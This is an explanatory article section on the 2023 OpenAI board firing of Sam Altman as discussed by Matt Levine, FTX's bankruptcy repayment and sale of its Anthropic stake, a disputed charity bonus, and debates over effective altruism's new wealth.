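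Levine defended the board's role more than its judgement. He guessed that the employees, who knew the technology but liked building it, were right, rather than the directors, who were "outside kibbitzers". He also doubted that destroying OpenAI would prevent a dangerous AI, since competitors would "gleefully hire the staff". He pointed out that a nonprofit can replace its directors more easily than its whole workforce.

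The main text of the item does not mention effective altruism, and its argument does not depend on it. Any outside directors who took OpenAI's stated mission seriously could have ended up in the same conflict. Effective altruism might still help explain why these directors took the mission seriously, so Levine's account is compatible with a mild version of the critics'. Levine returned to the theme in June 2024, joking in another passage Willison saved that OpenAI, founded to escape commercial pressures, now kept producing new companies founded to escape the commercial pressures at OpenAI. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) again began with a nonprofit that had a mission and a company that raised money.

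### Why the directors voted to fire him

Four votes make a majority on a board of six, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever. Later testimony suggests that Sutskever started the process. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the court in Musk's case that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, which means he began well before Toner's paper appeared. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner also testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns.

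Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before that conversation. He sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him for it. He had found Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. It is therefore unlikely that he was part of an effective altruist plot led by Toner.

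Toner said the board fired Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, not a single incident. For example, she testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had no vote but made a similar complaint. She testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Jurors also heard a former director blame a "toxic culture of lying", as Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

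Altman rejected these descriptions and testified that he was honest and trustworthy. Some of the evidence against him was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people concerned. He now considers second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the board's process was rushed and blamed its inexperience. These weaknesses matter a lot for deciding whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but less for judging the directors' motives, which depend on what they believed at the time. The trial did not settle the question either, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that in May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed those claims.

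Safety was still part of the complaint about honesty. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed OpenAI's safety review. Sutskever later conceded that he had not really known Altman's position on the review. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quoted another example from a New Yorker investigation of April 2026. An employee had asked McCauley whether she knew that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it during hours of briefing the board. The magazine also quoted Sutskever's conclusion that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Directors who thought AI could be catastrophic had an extra reason to care about a chief executive's candour. Many effective altruists hold that belief, but so did Sutskever, and OpenAI had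 written the same concern into its mission.

Several people denied that a dispute over safety had caused the firing. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive that Sunday, said he had checked before taking the job that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company published a summary that attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not release the full findings, and thezvi called the investigation "mostly fake" because of its narrow scope. The company also had a commercial interest in saying that its products were not the problem.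 Shear's statement is better evidence, since he was working for the directors who had fired Altman.

A struggle over the board may explain the timing. The New Yorker reported in 2023 that Altman, angry about Toner's paper, approached other directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors compared what he had told them, some thought he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. Directors who thought he had misrepresented them could have wanted to remove him whatever their views on philanthropy.

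The critics' best evidence is Toner's remark about destroying the company, which Sutskever confirmed in his deposition. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled her putting it even more bluntly. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that moment his answer was "definitely 'No'". The exchange shows that Toner was willing to put the mission far ahead of the business. But it took place after the firing, and she was interpreting OpenAI's mission, much as Levine did that week. No trial testimony has shown that she or McCauley voted on behalf of effective altruism or at the direction of any of its organisations.

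The testimony also complicates Levine's account of cautious outsiders restraining keen employees, because the chief scientist brought the complaint and the chief technology officer supplied much of the material. His account better explains why the board lost. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction, so even the director who had argued for the firing could not accept an OpenAI without its staff. Altman later made a similar point in a podcast interview that came up at the trial. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial*, he said that the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

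## Repaid customers, disputed charity and the Anthropic shares, 2024 to 2026

In his column of 9 May 2024, quoted in the blog post *The Philosophers' Stolen Castle* (2024), Levine returned to the question he had put to Bankman-Fried two years earlier. He compared three ways of combining a crypto casino with effective altruism. In the first, the owners keep a percentage of the bets and buy mosquito nets to protect poor people from malaria. Levine called this clever, and had once suggested FTX might be doing it. In the second, which he thought less clever but perhaps faster, they steal all the money and spend it on nets. In the third, they steal the money and buy a castle for effective altruist philosophers. Levine found this "even weirder" and proposed a class assignment: "Explain, using utilitarianism, how this is Good."

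He thought the second scheme was arguably closer to what Bankman-Fried had done, but it did not quite fit either, because FTX had recovered most of its clients' money and did not seem to have spent much of it on the world's poorest people. The giving records support him on the spending, since FTX's reported $190 million of philanthropy was a small fraction of the shortfall and the Future Fund gave mostly to other causes.

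The castle was Wytham Abbey, an English manor house that cost around $18 million. Effective Ventures apparently planned it as a retreat where the movement's thinkers could meet its donors, and later put it up for sale. The blogger, not Levine, writes that Bankman-Fried's donations to Effective Ventures paid for the house. The charity's settlement with the FTX estate gives reason to doubt this, because its British body returned only about $4.2 million in gifts from 2022, less than a quarter of the price. Unless the American body or earlier gifts made up the difference, most of the money came from another donor.

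### What full repayment meant

Cryptonewz (2024) reported that in January 2024 the estate pledged to pay customers 100% of what their holdings had been worth when FTX collapsed. Judge John Dorsey approved full repayment on that basis in October, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024). The estate's advisers had initially expected to recover much less.

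Full repayment meant paying customers the dollar value of their holdings at November 2022 prices, which were very low. Suppose one customer had $16,000 in cash at FTX and another had one bitcoin, then worth $16,000. Each has a claim for $16,000. The first gets back what she deposited, after waiting years. At the later price of $100,000 used in jk's *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000*, the second customer's $16,000 would buy 0.16 of a bitcoin, ignoring any interest. A customer who held Solana, which rose from about $20 to $200, could buy back a tenth of her coins.

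Bankruptcy law fixes values on one date because the estate has to divide a single pool of assets among people who held different things. The rule also made full repayment much easier, because the estate's crypto and investments rose in value after the bankruptcy while its debts to customers stayed at the old prices. If the debts had risen with the coins, the estate would probably have fallen far short of full repayment.

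Some customers asked the court to reject the November 2022 values. Kihyuk Nam and others later appealed against the whole plan, but in *In re* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware affirmed it that August. Levine's remark about recovering most of the client money is therefore fair, even understated, in dollar terms, but it leaves out most of the loss for people who had wanted to own bitcoin.

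### The Anthropic shares

The estate's most famous asset was its stake in Anthropic, which Alameda had bought for $500 million. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, dates the purchase to late 2021 and puts the original stake at 13.5%. Anthropic then issued shares to new investors, and by early 2024 FTX held 7.84%.

The estate first tried to sell its Anthropic stake in June 2023, but paused after bidders had spent months examining it, Cryptonewz (2024) reported. It went back to the court in February 2024 and got permission that month. In March it agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to Morse (2024), in *FTX hopes its valuable Anthropic stake could help make former customers whole*. The largest buyer was ATIC, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, which agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167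 shares, or $30 each. Other buyers included Jane Street and the Ford Foundation, so some of the later profit went to a charity. A second sale brought the total to about $1.336 billion, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026).

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The table compares the value of the old FTX holding with what Alameda paid and what the estate received.

| Date | Value of the holding | Multiple of purchase price | Multiple of sale price |
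|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, late 2021 | $0.5 billion | 1 | – |
| Sales, 2024 | $1.34 billion | 2.7 | 1 |
| Proposed listing price, $70 to $78 a share | $31–35 billion | 62–69 | 23–26 |
| First day's close, $97.17 a share | $43.3 billion | 87 | 32 |

The last figure comes from Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) and is right only if each 2024 share had become ten by the time of the listing. Huxiu counts 44.54 million shares in the FTX holding, which would be worth only $4.3 billion at $97.17 each. Anthropic's valuation is consistent with such a split. At $78 a share, the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, and a ten-for-one split would put the old FTX holding at about 2.5% of it. Without a split, the holding would have shrunk from 7.84% to 0.25%, which is hard to believe.

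Higher estimates usually don't account for the shares Anthropic issued after 2024. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculates the stake's value as 7.84% of a $1.5 trillion company. Each time a company sells new shares, an existing investor who buys none owns a smaller percentage of it.

In 2024 the FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares at a price that valued the whole company at about $17 billion. That was close to the $18 billion valuation at which Anthropic had sought money a few months earlier, as Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reported. These figures don't really support Grigera Naón's claim that the buyers paid "firesale prices", though Anthropic's value rose enormously after the sale.

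### Whether the shares vindicate Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried's lawyers asked the judge to let them mention the investment during his trial, according to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*. He is serving a 25-year sentence and still says he is innocent. He told Fox Business in June 2026 that he would welcome a pardon, as Li (2026) reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*. The Hindustan Times ran his October interview with The Economist under the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026). Grigera Naón reports that in November he complained to The New York Times about the sale of the shares and criticised the administrators who took over FTX.

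Together these statements suggest a larger defence, that customers got their money back and that the estate could have paid them much more with more patience. This defence has some merit, since at the first day's closing price the Anthropic shares alone would have covered an $8 billion shortfall more than five times.

But the 2024 share sales raised about a sixth of $8 billion, and the rest of the customers' repayment had to come from other assets. The estate's managers also could not have known what Anthropic would be worth in 2026. Keeping the shares would have meant leaving more than a billion dollars of the customers' recovery in one young, unprofitable company, when the customers had already waited more than a year.

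The customers had not agreed to that risk in 2021 either. They had left money on an exchange to trade, and they expected to be able to withdraw it whenever they liked. They would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, but FTX's owners would have kept the profit if FTX had survived. When customers asked for their deposits in November 2022, the Anthropic stake was no use to them, because nobody could quickly sell those shares in a private company for $500 million.

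Judging Bankman-Fried's investing by its best result is also misleading. Grigera Naón notes that he was illegally using customers' money for many other bets, and a person who makes enough risky bets will probably win one. The reasoning about risk that he defended in 2022 does little to justify his conduct, because expected value depends on the odds at the time of the bet. Anthropic's later success is some evidence that he saw its promise early, but not that he had a good chance of repaying depositors on demand, and it doesn't change the fact that he took their money.

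### "The" charity or "a" charity

While the estate was repaying customers, it was fighting over a much smaller sum that FTX had promised to charity. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former Jane Street trader, joined the FTX Foundation in the spring of 2022. jk reports that a shared Google document called "Final Ross Terms" promised Rheingans-Yoo a bonus of at least $1 million, half in cash and half as a donation to a charity of his choice. That September, Bankman-Fried awarded him $650,000 in cash and another $650,000 to direct to any effective altruist charity he wanted. FTX went bankrupt before he named one.

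In this dispute the estate owed the money, rather than trying to claw back an old gift from a charity. Rheingans-Yoo was a creditor, and the bankruptcy court had recognised his claim to the $650,000. He wanted the money to go to Manifold for Charity, the charitable arm of a prediction market. The FTX Recovery Trust, as the estate had become, objected because he sat on Manifold for Charity's board and because the Trust was suing Manifold over earlier payments. It also argued that the donation would continue a pattern at FTX of insiders giving creditors' money to their friends' charities. It was reasonable for the Trust to raise the conflict of interest.

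Rheingans-Yoo then offered to send the money to 1Day Sooner, which promotes trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines faster. The trust's lawyers refused this too. They argued that the court's order let him pay "the" effective altruist charity, meaning one particular charity, and that he had already chosen Manifold. Levine began his column of 22 January 2026, *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, under the heading "'The' vs. 'a'".

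Rheingans-Yoo called the trust's opposition a "vendetta" and asked for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). The trust replied that his request was meant to deter it from pursuing its claims, according to Perera's *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation* (2025).

Judge Karen Owens ruled for Rheingans-Yoo on 20 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026) reported that she found the trust had no credible basis for opposing the gift to 1Day Sooner. She also granted his request for sanctions and said that the dispute had harmed the estate, the claimant and the court, according to jk. Sullivan (2026), in *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*, reported that she thought the trust's efforts had hurt everyone involved. Two days later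 the trust filed notice of an appeal to the federal district court in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

The trust may have persisted partly because of a larger case. In July 2023 the estate had sued Rheingans-Yoo, Nick Beckstead and others for $71.6 million that went to six life sciences companies through the FTX Foundation and Latona Biosciences Group. The estate alleged that Latona was a sham nonprofit and that nobody had properly checked the investments. Rheingans-Yoo denied this, saying he had analysed each investment carefully and known nothing of the fraud.

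jk's article repeats a contrast, without naming its author, between the old FTX, which moved crypto traders' money to effective altruist charities, and the bankrupt one, which moves money to lawyers. The figures give the joke some force. By January 2025 the bankruptcy had paid $948 million in legal and advisory fees, five times the philanthropy that FTX had reported. The estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, charged as much as $2,165 an hour for a partner. At that rate, $650,000 buys 300 hours. Still, the fees also paid for the work of finding and selling the assets that repaid customers, which the contrast leaves out.

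### Anthropic's new fortunes

Anthropic's listing restarted the argument about rich effective altruists. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, cites a January essay in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that each founder had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Anthropic has also announced a public benefit fund that commits some of its shares to charities. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, links to a TechCrunch report that the listing could bring charities $156 billion. That would be about 800 times FTX's reported philanthropy, but the amount depends on the share price and on people keeping their pledges.

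FTX's money helped build these fortunes. Huxiu reports that when Alameda invested, Anthropic had about 40 employees and had raised $124 million in its previous round. Other investors might have provided the money instead, so FTX cannot take credit for everything that followed. But if Anthropic's founders and staff give away what they have pledged, and effective altruist causes get even a small part of it, the investment may have done more to fund the movement than all of FTX's grants.

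The critics' doubts are more about the donors than about the sums involved. Stock, a philosopher, argues that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what suits them is good for everyone, and gives the example of buying mansions to attract rich converts. Shultz objects to people who think their superior grasp of the future entitles them to decide where so much money should go. He is also unimpressed that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela keep their distance from the movement. Dario said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and Shultz points out that Dario was involved with the charity evaluator GiveWell as far back as 2008.

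In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026), an economist, objects that Silicon Valley takes credit for methods that development economists such as Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered with randomised trials. She may be right, but who first measured the benefits of mosquito nets does not affect how well they work. Her more serious complaint is that promises to give money away do not excuse recklessness in making it. She cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which devotes more than 90 pages to risks and warns that the company's technology could be catastrophic for humanity.

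The usual reply, which Shultz quotes from CNN, is that if AI could be catastrophic, it is important for "the 'good guys' to control the technology". Anthropic's donors also differ from Bankman-Fried because they are pledging their own shares, not other people's deposits. That puts them nearer to the first of Levine's three schemes, in which a business makes money lawfully and gives the proceeds away. But the "good guys" argument depends on Anthropic making dangerous AI less likely. If it instead speeds up a race to build such systems, many of the people exposed to the risk never bought its shares or used its products, and a donation to charity does not get their consent.
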